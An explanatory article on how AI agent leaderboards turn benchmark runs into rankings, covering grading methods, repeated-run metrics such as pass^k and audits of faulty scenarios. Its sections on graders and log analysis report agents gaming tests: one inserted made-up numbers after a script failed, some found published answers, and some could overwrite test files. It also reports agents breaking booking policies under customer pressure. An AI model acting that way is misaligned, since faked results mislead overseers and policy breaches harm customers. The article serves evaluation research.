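# Leaderboards for autonomous AI agents: how scenario results become rankings, and what the rankings show about reliability

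## What an agent leaderboard is and how a score is made

An agent leaderboard is a published ranking of AI agents by their results on a common set of test situations. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, for example to look up a record, run a program, click through a website or cancel a booking. Developers quote results from such tests when they release new models. Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, reports in its announcement *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen have all done so with τ-bench.

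Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and runs the loop that feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step. Without a scaffold, a model can only return text. A leaderboard score nearly always measures a model and a scaffold together, though most people read the leaderboard as a ranking of models.

### One airline customer, from first message to published row

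In the airline part of τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. The agent has a booking database, a written company policy and tools for searching and changing bookings. In one example, the customer has the user ID mia_li_2017 and private instructions to change her most recent reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline cannot make the change, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The agent's instructions give the time, 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and the policy, which forbids modifying a basic economy ticket, or cancelling it more than 24 hours after booking.

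A scenario consists of a starting state, a goal and a rule for judging the result. Many benchmarks call it a task. A single attempt at a scenario is a run, which papers also call a rollout, episode or trial.

The evaluation harness, the software that conducts the test, starts the run by loading a fresh copy of the database and launching the simulated customer. The scaffold passes the model the conversation so far and the list of tools, and the model returns either a message to the customer or a tool call. An early call looks up the reservation, which is a basic economy ticket booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May.

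That timestamp makes the scenario difficult. Only 21 hours have passed, so the policy rules out a change but still allows a cancellation. A correct agent declines the change, cancels the ticket and books a new flight to San Francisco. An agent might fail by calling the tool for changing flights anyway, or by seeing yesterday's date and refusing to cancel.

When the conversation ends, a grader scores the result. The grader can be code, another AI model or a person. τ-bench uses code that compares the final database with a reference copy of what it should contain. In some scenarios, the code also checks that the agent's messages include a required piece of information. The agent scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, so an agent that books the wrong flight gets 0 even if it was polite throughout.

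The harness then repeats the procedure for the other scenarios. A fixed set of scenarios with its graders is a benchmark, and the original airline set has 50 scenarios. The success rate, which many papers call accuracy, is the number of successful runs divided by the number of runs. With one run per scenario, Mia Li's booking counts for two percentage points. The maintainers publish each score in a row that also lists the model, scaffold and settings. These five rows come from Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline*, one page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). "High" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

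| Rank | Scaffold | Model | Scenarios passed | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAU-bench Tool Calling | o4-mini High | 28 of 50 | 56% | $11.36 |
| 2 | HAL Generalist Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 of 50 | 56% | $42.11 |
| 4 | HAL Generalist Agent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 27 of 50 | 54% | $180.49 |
| 9 | TAU-bench Tool Calling | DeepSeek V3 | 22 of 50 | 44% | $5.43 |
| 19 | TAU-bench Tool Calling | Gemini 2.0 Flash High | 14 of 50 | 28% | $0.31 |

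Second and fourth place are one scenario apart. The "Runs" column counts complete passes through the benchmark, and it shows 1 in all 26 rows, so the board doesn't show whether o4-mini would pass the same 28 scenarios on a second attempt. The same model at the same setting also ranks 24th, with a score of 18%, when run in a different scaffold.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A group led from Princeton University built HAL, originally to make comparisons like these on equal terms. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose nine benchmarks in web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. They found that earlier work had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold on only two of these benchmarks. They then carried out 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000. The average run cost a little under two dollars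 and used roughly 115,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Most of the engineering went into the harness. An agent only needs to expose one Python function that accepts a scenario's input and returns its responses. The harness starts the agent on one of several hundred virtual machines, logs every call to the model, calculates the cost of the tokens and collects the graded results. Running in parallel, evaluations that would have taken weeks one after another took hours.

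HAL also differs from most earlier leaderboards by showing cost alongside success rate. On each benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues plot the two against each other and mark the Pareto frontier, the line of agents that give the best success rate for a given budget. They join neighbouring agents on the frontier with straight lines because a company could send some of its jobs to one agent and the rest to another. An agent below the frontier has a lower success rate than another agent, or a mix of two, could achieve for the same money. The most expensive model they tested, Claude Opus 4.1, reached the frontier on one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose input tokens cost 150 times less, reached it on seven. A ranking by success rate alone would have put Flash near the bottom of the airline board.

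Princeton University's *HAL* site now lists 26,597 runs. Its maintainers say they have paused adding new models while they work on measuring the reliability of agents, so the newest models on the airline board date from August 2025. By 2026, Sierra was reporting that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom scenarios on the first attempt. Sierra has corrected many of the original scenarios, which may account for some of that rise.

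### Why agents are harder to score than models that answer questions

A question-answering test is simple to administer because the model reads a question and returns text, a grader compares the text with a key, and nothing else changes. Almost none of this is true of agents. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that the move to tool-using agents has changed what an evaluation has to measure.

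An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, and no mistake can be undone, a ten-step job succeeds 74% of the time and a twenty-step job 54%. Real agents do better than this because they notice and repair some of their errors. On two of the HAL benchmarks, which involve writing scientific code and reproducing published research, almost every run had at least one failed tool call, and many of those runs still succeeded. A grader that checks only the final state cannot distinguish a run without errors from one in which the agent recovered from them.

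Agents also change the environment they are tested in, so the harness must restore the database before every run. A more serious problem is that a score may not distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's credit card details. They searched the logs of their runs and found agents doing similar things, such as booking flights with the wrong card.

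Two agents can reach the same result at very different costs, because one may take many more steps and model prices vary widely. On Online Mind2Web, a test of navigating live websites, the top entry scored 42% for $171 and the next scored 40% for $1,577. Cost also limits what researchers can test. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 off that benchmark because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

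Finally, the same agent can pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Language models generate text partly at random, the simulated customer is also a language model, and a small difference in the second message can lead to a different tool call in the tenth. In March 2026, for example, Sierra tested GPT-5.2 on new banking scenarios that require the agent to search a large collection of company documents. It passed 25.5% of them on the first attempt, but its score for passing the same scenario four times out of four was 9.3%.

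The test environment can also cause failures. In about 40% of the failed runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined on three benchmarks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some of those runs would have failed anyway, but a success rate still measures the agent, the harness and the test environment together. It also includes any grading mistakes. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the set, 24 of the 50 original airline scenarios have known faults in their wording or grading.

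### The kinds of leaderboard now running

The simplest kind of leaderboard covers one benchmark. Anyone can submit to Sierra's leaderboard for τ-bench, which marks an entry as verified if the submitter supplies complete recordings of the runs. The benchmark has changed several times. Barres, one of its developers, dates the current version, τ³-bench, to 18 March 2026. It has 375 scenarios in airline, retail, telecom and banking, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, handles such changes with a separate leaderboard for each version, and its *Leaderboards* page identifies the one entrants should use.

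Other publishers combine many benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. In October 2026, the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page listed nine component tests under knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. By then, the firm had moved two versions of τ-bench to its list of legacy tests. The tests in such an index change as the leading models improve, so a model's scores from different years may not measure the same thing.

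HAL is the main example of a leaderboard for whole agent systems. It lists the scaffold in a separate column, and one model can appear in several rows. The same group now also runs a reliability leaderboard, which reports consistency, predictability and robustness alongside the success rate, plus a safety score based on how well agents comply with rules and how much harm their violations cause. A leaderboard can also rank agents on safety alone, using scenarios written to tempt or trick them into doing damage.

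Simulated driving has had agent leaderboards for years. On the CARLA Leaderboard, named after an open-source driving simulator, the agent is the driving software and a scenario is a route through a virtual town, with events such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. The agent's score rises with the distance it completes and falls each time it has a collision or runs a red light, so unlike in τ-bench, the score also depends on what happened along the way.

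### Success, reliability and readiness

People look to these rankings to answer three questions. One is how often an agent succeeds, which the success rate measures for the scenarios in the benchmark, within some margin of error.

Another is how reliable the agent is: how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves, and how bad its failures are. Two agents that each pass 28 of the 50 airline scenarios can differ greatly in reliability. One might pass the same 28 every time and tell the customer when it can't handle a request, while the other might pass a different 28 on each attempt and cancel the wrong ticket when it fails. Ranking agents by reliability can therefore change their order. On the reliability board for the original airline set, the agent with the highest success rate, 58.8%, comes third, behind one that succeeds 54.4% of the time.

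Operational readiness means an agent's fitness for a particular job, with particular permissions and supervision, at a risk that somebody has agreed to accept. HAL lists buyers of agents among its intended users, and readiness is presumably what they most want to know about. It depends on the job as well as the agent. An airline might reasonably let an agent propose changes for a human clerk to approve, but not let the same agent cancel tickets unsupervised. The airline would also have to consider its operational profile, meaning how often each kind of request arises. Mia Li's request counts for 2% of the airline benchmark, but requests like hers might make up a tenth of a real airline's calls or almost none. A wrong cancellation might cost the airline a refund or leave a family stranded overnight.

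## How a single run is graded

One wrong verdict moves an agent's score on the airline leaderboard by two percentage points. Graders differ mainly in the evidence they use. Some check only the results of the agent's work, while others review the whole conversation, and the two kinds tend to make different mistakes.

### Comparing the final state with a reference

For Mia Li's request, τ-bench's reference database contains one cancellation and one new booking. According to *VerifierBench* (2026), the grader of τ²-bench, the second version, has three parts, which check the database, the agent's actions and what the agent told the customer.

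Comparing databases is fast and almost free, and it always gives the same result for the same evidence. If it covers the whole database, it also catches changes nobody asked for, such as a second cancelled ticket. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls τ-bench's criterion rigorous and deterministic. It is deterministic, but its rigor is limited because it ignores how the agent reached the final state. An agent that cancels Mia Li's ticket without checking when she bought it can still pass, because the policy happens to allow the cancellation. Rabinovich and colleagues, cited in Im's *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the airline database broke the policy even when the final state was correct.

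An agent can also pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. An agent should be able to complete a scenario only if it has the ability under test, and a pass should mean that it completed the scenario. Seven of the ten benchmarks assessed in the paper failed the first requirement, and seven failed the second. In 38% of τ-bench's original airline scenarios, the customer wants something impossible, so the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Returning empty responses scores only 6% in the retail scenarios.

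τ²-bench still has many scenarios of this type. *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline scenarios in which the reference solution makes no change to the database. A check on the agent's messages may catch some silent agents, but the database alone can't separate a reasoned refusal from silence. Publishing a row for a do-nothing agent would at least show readers where the floor is.

### Running tests on the agent's work

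Coding benchmarks usually grade with scripted tests. SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project to patch. It then applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the human fix. The patch must make the failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. Terminal-Bench similarly runs tests on the virtual computer where the agent has been working.

Tests can accept solutions that their author never imagined, as long as the program behaves correctly, but they only cover the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues review found wrong patches passing on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had already checked by hand. Those errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. On KernelBench, where agents write programs for graphics chips, the tests varied the numbers in the input but never its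 shape or its layout in memory, so the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without fixing anything.

Researchers can measure how strict a set of tests is, without waiting for an agent to fool it, by altering a correct solution and checking whether it still passes. *Veritas* applied this method to 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, and the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement of the task, so the tests wrongly passed ten.

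Some qualities are hard to test. A study by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed (cited in Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Many of the objections concerned readability and the project's coding standards.

### Rubrics and partial credit

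A rubric lists a scenario's requirements and gives credit for each. This helps on long tasks, where an agent might meet nine requirements and miss one. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, agents completed fewer than 10% of the full problems, so a pass-or-fail score barely separates them. When Kapoor and colleagues studied what successful runs had in common, they counted a SciCode run as a success if it passed any of its subtasks. On AssistantBench, a test of web research that awards fractions of a point, they set the threshold at 0.75. Different thresholds would have given different success rates for the same runs, so readers need to know which ones were used.

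Partial credit can also give a worse outcome a higher score. Suppose a rubric for Mia Li's scenario gave 25% each for finding the reservation, declining the change, cancelling the ticket and booking the new flight. An agent that stopped after cancelling the ticket would score 75% but leave Mia Li without a flight. An agent that stopped after declining the change would score only 50%, although she would still have her ticket.

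Some benchmarks guard against this by requiring several graders to agree. In *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, a run succeeds only if it passes a check of the outcome, a set of rules about the process and an AI judge. But each added grader is another chance for a good run to be failed by mistake. If three graders each wrongly failed 5% of good runs, independently of one another, only 86% of good runs would pass all three.

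### AI judges and human reviewers

An AI judge is a language model that reads the record of a run and returns a verdict. It can recognise a correct answer with unexpected wording, and it needs no reference answer. Companies that have deployed agents rarely have reference answers, so many rely on judges.

Im tested whether a judge can stand in for a benchmark's own grading. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini worked through 90 airline and retail scenarios from τ²-bench, three times under each of four safeguard settings, for a total of 2,160 runs. Im then scored every run in four ways:

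- τ²-bench's own code, which has the reference answer
- a GPT-4.1 mini judge that reads the transcript
- the same judge with the company policy added
- a simple rule that asks whether the scenario calls for a change to the database and whether the agent made one

The judge graded each run twice and gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of cases, but it agreed with τ²-bench's code on only 56.2% of runs. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a run that the code had failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the code failed.

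To find out which grader was right, two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any of the verdicts. Im weighted the sample to represent all 2,160 runs. The judge disagreed with the people about whether the agent had handled the request correctly on about 42% of runs, nearly always because it passed a run that they had failed. The benchmark's code was also imperfect, disagreeing with them on 18%.

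In eleven of the labelled runs, the agent changed the database when it should have left it alone (a forbidden write). In one of these, the agent cancelled a reservation against the policy, but the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run. Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and stronger judges. The last column below counts the judges' mistakes on the 55 runs that people had found fully correct.

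| Grader | Forbidden writes passed, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| τ²-bench's own code | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule caught all 11, but that is less impressive than it looks because Im's definition of a forbidden write includes an unexpected change to the database, which is what the rule detects. The rule is much weaker on other errors. People found 53 runs in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of them, while τ²-bench's code caught 40. Most of the runs the rule missed contained a change that the scenario called for, but with the wrong details or at the wrong time. The rule also requires someone to specify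 in advance which requests should lead to a change.

The judges' results are more worrying. Giving the policy to the weaker judges made almost no difference, but giving it to GPT-5.6 Sol turned a lenient judge into one that failed 40 of 55 good runs. Newer models may have the same problem. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges looked for the mistake in failed runs, with ten successful runs mixed in. Judges built on GPT-6 reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. One human annotator reported a mistake in none of them, and another reported a mistake in one. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a team should measure a judge's strictness again whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

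Researchers treat human reviewers' labels as the standard because reviewers can use all the evidence and apply common sense. Reviewers can also record where a run went wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers replay a failed run with its screenshots and mark the earliest error that seriously reduced the chance of success, ignoring harmless exploration.

But people also disagree. Im's two annotators answered three questions about each of 120 runs and differed on at least one question in 62 runs. The hardest question was whether the agent had complied with the policy. Even after the annotators met to settle their criteria, they agreed on this question only 74% of the time. None of Im's four main graders matched the final labels on it better than a rule that labeled every run compliant.

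### What a zero leaves out

A score of zero doesn't show how much harm a failure did. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project.

In one airline run in the HAL logs, the customer had a budget of $1,000 and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. In another, the agent refunded $200 when its instructions authorised $100. All the examples of this kind that Kapoor and colleagues list come from a scaffold they later withdrew, so the examples show that agents can make such errors but provide little evidence of how often they do.

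An agent can also cause harm while completing its task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 scenarios built around side effects that the user never authorised. In one, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to 11 a.m., and the guest list includes people from outside the company. The agent can move the meeting as requested but also send all of them unwanted invitations. A grader that checks only the meeting time would give this run full marks.

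Reading the records can reveal differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked at airline scenarios in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo passed about the same share of scenarios in all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in.

### Failures that were not the agent's fault

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, in which agents operated websites and desktop software through the screen. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

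They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the job but the grader marked it as a failure. On WebArena, for example, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. In the other seven (4.7%), the scenario was broken. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

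If graders fail half of an agent's runs and 10.7% of those verdicts are wrong, the agent's true success rate is about 55%, not 50%. This assumes that every pass is correct, which Dong and colleagues didn't check. Their estimate also depends on who reviews the runs and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, the two AI models found 8 and 6 grader errors, compared with 14 and 10 with screenshots.

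The airline scenarios in τ-bench show how much faulty scenarios can distort a score. Amazon researchers, like HAL, count 24 faulty ones. Kirgis and colleagues did their own audit and found 25, of which 20 were also on Amazon's list. They sorted the faults into three groups:

- In nine scenarios, the expected answer conflicts with the company policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
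- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer are ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grading code contains an error, such as a passenger whose name differs between two records.

The first group is especially damaging, because an agent fails by following the rules.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty scenarios, the share of scenarios that agents passed in all five runs, averaged across 13 agents, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty scenarios. Some rise was inevitable because the audit began by looking for scenarios that nearly every agent failed. But the researchers also checked each scenario by hand, and most of the faults they list would defeat a competent human clerk too. Princeton University now publishes a separate board for the 26 scenarios without known faults. The highest success rate there is 83.1%,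 compared with 58.8% on the reliability board for the original 50.

### Passes that should not count

Errors in the agent's favour are harder to find, because few people investigate a success. Kapoor and colleagues searched for them by having GPT-5 read the logs of 2,184 runs on four benchmarks.

On AssistantBench, they found eight cases in which an agent browsing the web came across the benchmark's own answers, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Not all of these were cheating. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the question but continued its search without using the answer, and in another, GPT-4.1 saw the answer and decided not to use it. A grader that only compares answers can't distinguish an agent that copied the answer from one that did the research.

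Agents also took shortcuts on CORE-Bench, which asks them to rerun the code behind a published paper and report the results. After a script failed, DeepSeek V3 edited the file and inserted made-up numbers. An agent using o4-mini searched the code for a chart's axis label without producing the chart. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test may not work there, even if it is arguably efficient on the test itself.

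The most serious problem was in a scaffold from τ-bench's official code that showed the model some worked examples before each scenario. The log analysis revealed that the file of examples contained scenarios from the test itself, which the success rates alone would not have shown. By then, Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 running the scaffold with various models. They left the results out of their analysis, and Princeton University announced their removal from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025.

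### Checking graders when nobody can read every run

The usual defence of automatic grading is that nothing else is practical at this scale, and it's a strong argument. If a person needed ten minutes to review a run, HAL's 21,730 runs would take more than 3,600 hours. By contrast, Im paid about $88 in model fees to carry out and judge all 2,160 runs, or roughly four cents each. Human graders would also disagree with one another, and a benchmark that took months to grade would be out of date before the results appeared.

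Automatic graders still need to be checked. Several checks take little effort because developers only need to do them once per scenario. They can run an agent that does nothing and confirm that it fails, then run the reference solution and confirm that it passes. On TB-Science, a benchmark graded the same way as Terminal-Bench, the reference solution earned full marks on only 40 of 70 tasks in the setup that *Veritas* describes. People can also review the scenarios before release. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with emotional customers, reports that a review of all 580 of its scenarios found 101 that needed correction.

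After the runs, people can audit a sample of the verdicts. For *DocOps* (2026), a document-editing benchmark, reviewers checked 128 of the scripted grader's decisions and agreed with 122. Of the six errors, three were false passes and three were false failures. An audit like this corrects only the verdicts it covers, but if the sample includes both passes and failures, readers can use it to estimate how often the grader is wrong and whether false passes or false failures are more common.

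Having an AI model read the logs extends the search to runs that no person has time to open. Kirgis and colleagues defend this against the objection that it only adds another AI judge with the same weaknesses. They argue that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than completing the scenario, and that reading a log costs less than producing another run. Results from HAL partly support them. When people checked samples of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged, they agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, but nobody measured how many cases GPT-5 had missed.

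AI readers did worse when Kirgis and colleagues used them to look for faulty airline scenarios. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 scenarios, including 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified as faulty by hand and 12 that they considered sound. The flags are still useful for deciding which scenarios a person should read first, but deleting every flagged scenario would have removed nearly half of the sound ones.

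## Repeated runs: average success, success every time, and margins of error

An agent's score depends partly on chance, even if the grader makes no mistakes. On the airline board, o4-mini passed 28 of 50 scenarios in its only run through the benchmark, and a second run might have given 25 or 31. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary. With them, agents can also be ranked by the share of scenarios they pass every time, which can give a different order from ranking by average success.

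### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a scenario, its success rate on that scenario is c/n. Its success rate on the benchmark is the average of these rates over all the scenarios. For a group of k runs, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

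pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper that introduced the customer-service benchmark, proposed pass^k for jobs in which every attempt counts. If an agent handles three customers correctly and cancels the fourth one's ticket by mistake, the three good conversations are no help to the fourth customer.

A leaderboard can estimate both measures from the same runs. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates for one scenario are:

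pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass^k formula gives the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The pass@k formula gives 1 minus the share in which every run failed. If an agent passes three runs out of five, for example, those five runs form ten possible pairs. Three pairs contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. The leaderboard then averages these figures over the scenarios.

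The formulas only work if the runs are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that earlier attempts therefore must not change the environment for later ones, which is another reason for the harness to restore the database before each run.

### Two agents with the same average

Agent X succeeds 90% of the time on half of the scenarios and 30% of the time on the rest. Agent Y succeeds 60% of the time on all of them.

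| Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Y | 60% | 0.97 | 0.13 |

For X, pass^4 is the average of 0.9⁴ (0.656) and 0.3⁴ (0.008). For Y, it is 0.6⁴. The two measures rank the agents in opposite orders, and which order matters depends on the job. A programmer who can run four attempts and test them all should prefer Y. A company whose agent acts directly on customers' accounts should probably prefer X, especially if it can identify the easier half of requests and send the rest to a person.

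Pass^4 has to be measured with repeated runs because it can't be calculated from the average alone. Raising the average to the fourth power gives 0.13 for both agents, which is right for Y but much too low for X. An agent's best scenarios account for most of its pass^k, and an average doesn't show how good they are. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when the chance of success varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average raised to the power k. For k = 2, the difference is exactly the variance of the success chances across scenarios. X's pass^2 is 0.45, which is higher than Y's 0.36 by 0.09, the variance of X's chances.

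The error can be large. For GPT-5.2 on Sierra's banking scenarios, raising the success rate of 25.5% to the fourth power predicts a pass^4 of 0.4%, far below the actual 9.3%. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of scenarios on which the agent never fails, which may be well above zero.

pass^k doesn't isolate consistency, because an agent's success rate also affects it. An agent that fails every scenario every time is perfectly consistent and has a pass^k of zero, which is why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores the consistency of outcomes separately.

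### ThinkingBox: 20 runs at each of 507 scenarios

The largest published comparison of this kind is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and four universities. It tested 18 models on ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business workflows at five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. Each model attempted every workflow 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model.

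In one scenario from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent has to ask for the booking reference, add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. As in τ-bench, the grader compares the final records with the expected ones, so an agent fails if it tells the guest the request is on file but the preference field is still empty. In 30 of the 507 scenarios, including this one, an AI judge also checks the final message, which here must warn that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

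Checking the records was important because 67% of the 79,853 failed runs that Li and colleagues reviewed looked complete from the outside. In those runs, the agent had ended the conversation normally, had called a tool that changes records, and had received no error from its last tool call.

The table shows six of the models. The last column counts the scenarios that a model passed in some runs and failed in others.

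| Model | Success rate | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 times | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% | 334 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% | 358 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to a real example of agents X and Y. Their success rates differ by less than one percentage point, but Astra passed 231 scenarios in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3 passed only 68. Astra also failed more scenarios in every run, 147 compared with Kimi-K3's 31. Astra ranks fifth of the 18 models by success rate and second by success in all 20 runs.

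Those percentages for passing all 20 times come from the paper's counts of scenarios rather than its pass^20 column, which differs. For GPT-5.4, Microsoft's article gives a pass^20 of 25.25% (128 of 507 scenarios), while the paper gives 30.62%, even though both report the same success rate and counts for the model. To calculate pass^20, the paper raises the model's observed success rate on each scenario to the 20th power and averages the results. Li and colleagues chose this method because the usual estimator gives zero for any scenario with fewer than k successes (here, 20), so it hardly separates models on difficult scenarios.

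Their method does separate them, but it overstates pass^20. If an agent's true success rate on a scenario is 95%, its true pass^20 is 0.36, but the method gives 0.52 on average with 20 runs. The paper's figure for Claude Opus 5, however, matches the strict count of 241 scenarios, so the column seems to mix the two methods. Opus 5 leads Astra by 0.6 points in that column and by 2.0 points on the strict count.

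Occasional grading mistakes also distort pass^k more when k is high. If a grader wrongly failed 2% of good runs at random, a perfect agent would have a success rate of 98% but a pass^20 of only 67%.

### CAR-bench and "deployment-ready consistency"

Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, tested language models as voice assistants for cars. The agent has 58 tools for navigation, charging, climate control and similar jobs. It must also follow 19 policies, one of which forbids using the high beams and fog lights together. The original benchmark had 240 scenarios:

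- 100 ordinary requests
- 90 requests that the agent can't fulfil because a tool or a piece of information is missing, so the correct response is to admit it
- 50 ambiguous requests, where the agent must look up the driver's preferences or ask a question before acting

By September 2026, the public set had 254 scenarios, according to *Policy as Code* (2026). Each agent runs every scenario three times, and the leaderboard ranks agents by pass^3, giving equal weight to the three groups.

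In June 2026, the board listed only the organisers' own baseline entries. Claude Opus 4.6 led with a pass^3 of 0.58, followed by GPT-5 with 0.54, GPT-5.2 with 0.53 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 0.52. Going by average success, GPT-5.2 would have come first with 0.68, just ahead of Opus 4.6 with 0.67. (A note on the page describes the column of averages as the share of scenarios solved at least once, which would be pass@3. The numbers are ordinary success rates.)

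The page for CAR-bench states that pass^3 "measures deployment-ready consistency, not average performance". This is a reasonable thing to measure because drivers repeat requests and notice when the car responds differently. On the ambiguous requests, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on 68% of scenarios but all three times on only 36%, a gap that a single run would not have revealed.

But pass^3 here measures repeatability under fixed conditions, so "deployment-ready" is too strong a term. The three runs share the same instructions, starting state, tools and databases, and only the model's own randomness and the simulated driver's wording vary. A real assistant would also have to cope with a request it had never seen, a failed network connection or two passengers talking at once. Kirmayr and colleagues list conversations with several users among their benchmark's omissions.

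Randomness settings also differed between models. Kirmayr and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's text is, to 0 where they could "to minimize variance". The companies behind Claude and GPT-5 require a temperature of 1 when those models reason before answering, so the consistency test was harder for some agents than for others. A company that plans to run an agent at another temperature can also learn little about its consistency from results at 0.

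Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change what the test measures. Suppose a temperature of 0 made each scenario's more likely outcome certain. Agent Y would then pass every scenario. Agent X would pass half of them every time and the rest never, so its success rate would fall from 60% to 50% while its pass^4 rose from 0.33 to 0.50.

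Kirmayr and colleagues chose three runs because that number separates the models well, while higher values of k pushed scores towards a limit. The choice has little to do with deployment either. An agent that fails a scenario one time in five will still pass all three runs about half the time, so three successes in a row are weak evidence that it is reliable on that scenario. Showing that a failure is rare takes many more runs.

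Finally, some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated driver. Kirmayr and colleagues read through GPT-5's failures in five runs of every scenario and found simulator errors in 12 of 500 runs on ordinary requests, 22 of 450 on impossible ones and 7 of 250 on ambiguous ones. These errors are infrequent, but a single one can keep a scenario from counting as a success in all five runs. Scenarios that failed only because of simulator errors lowered GPT-5's pass^5 by 6, 9 and 8 points respectively.

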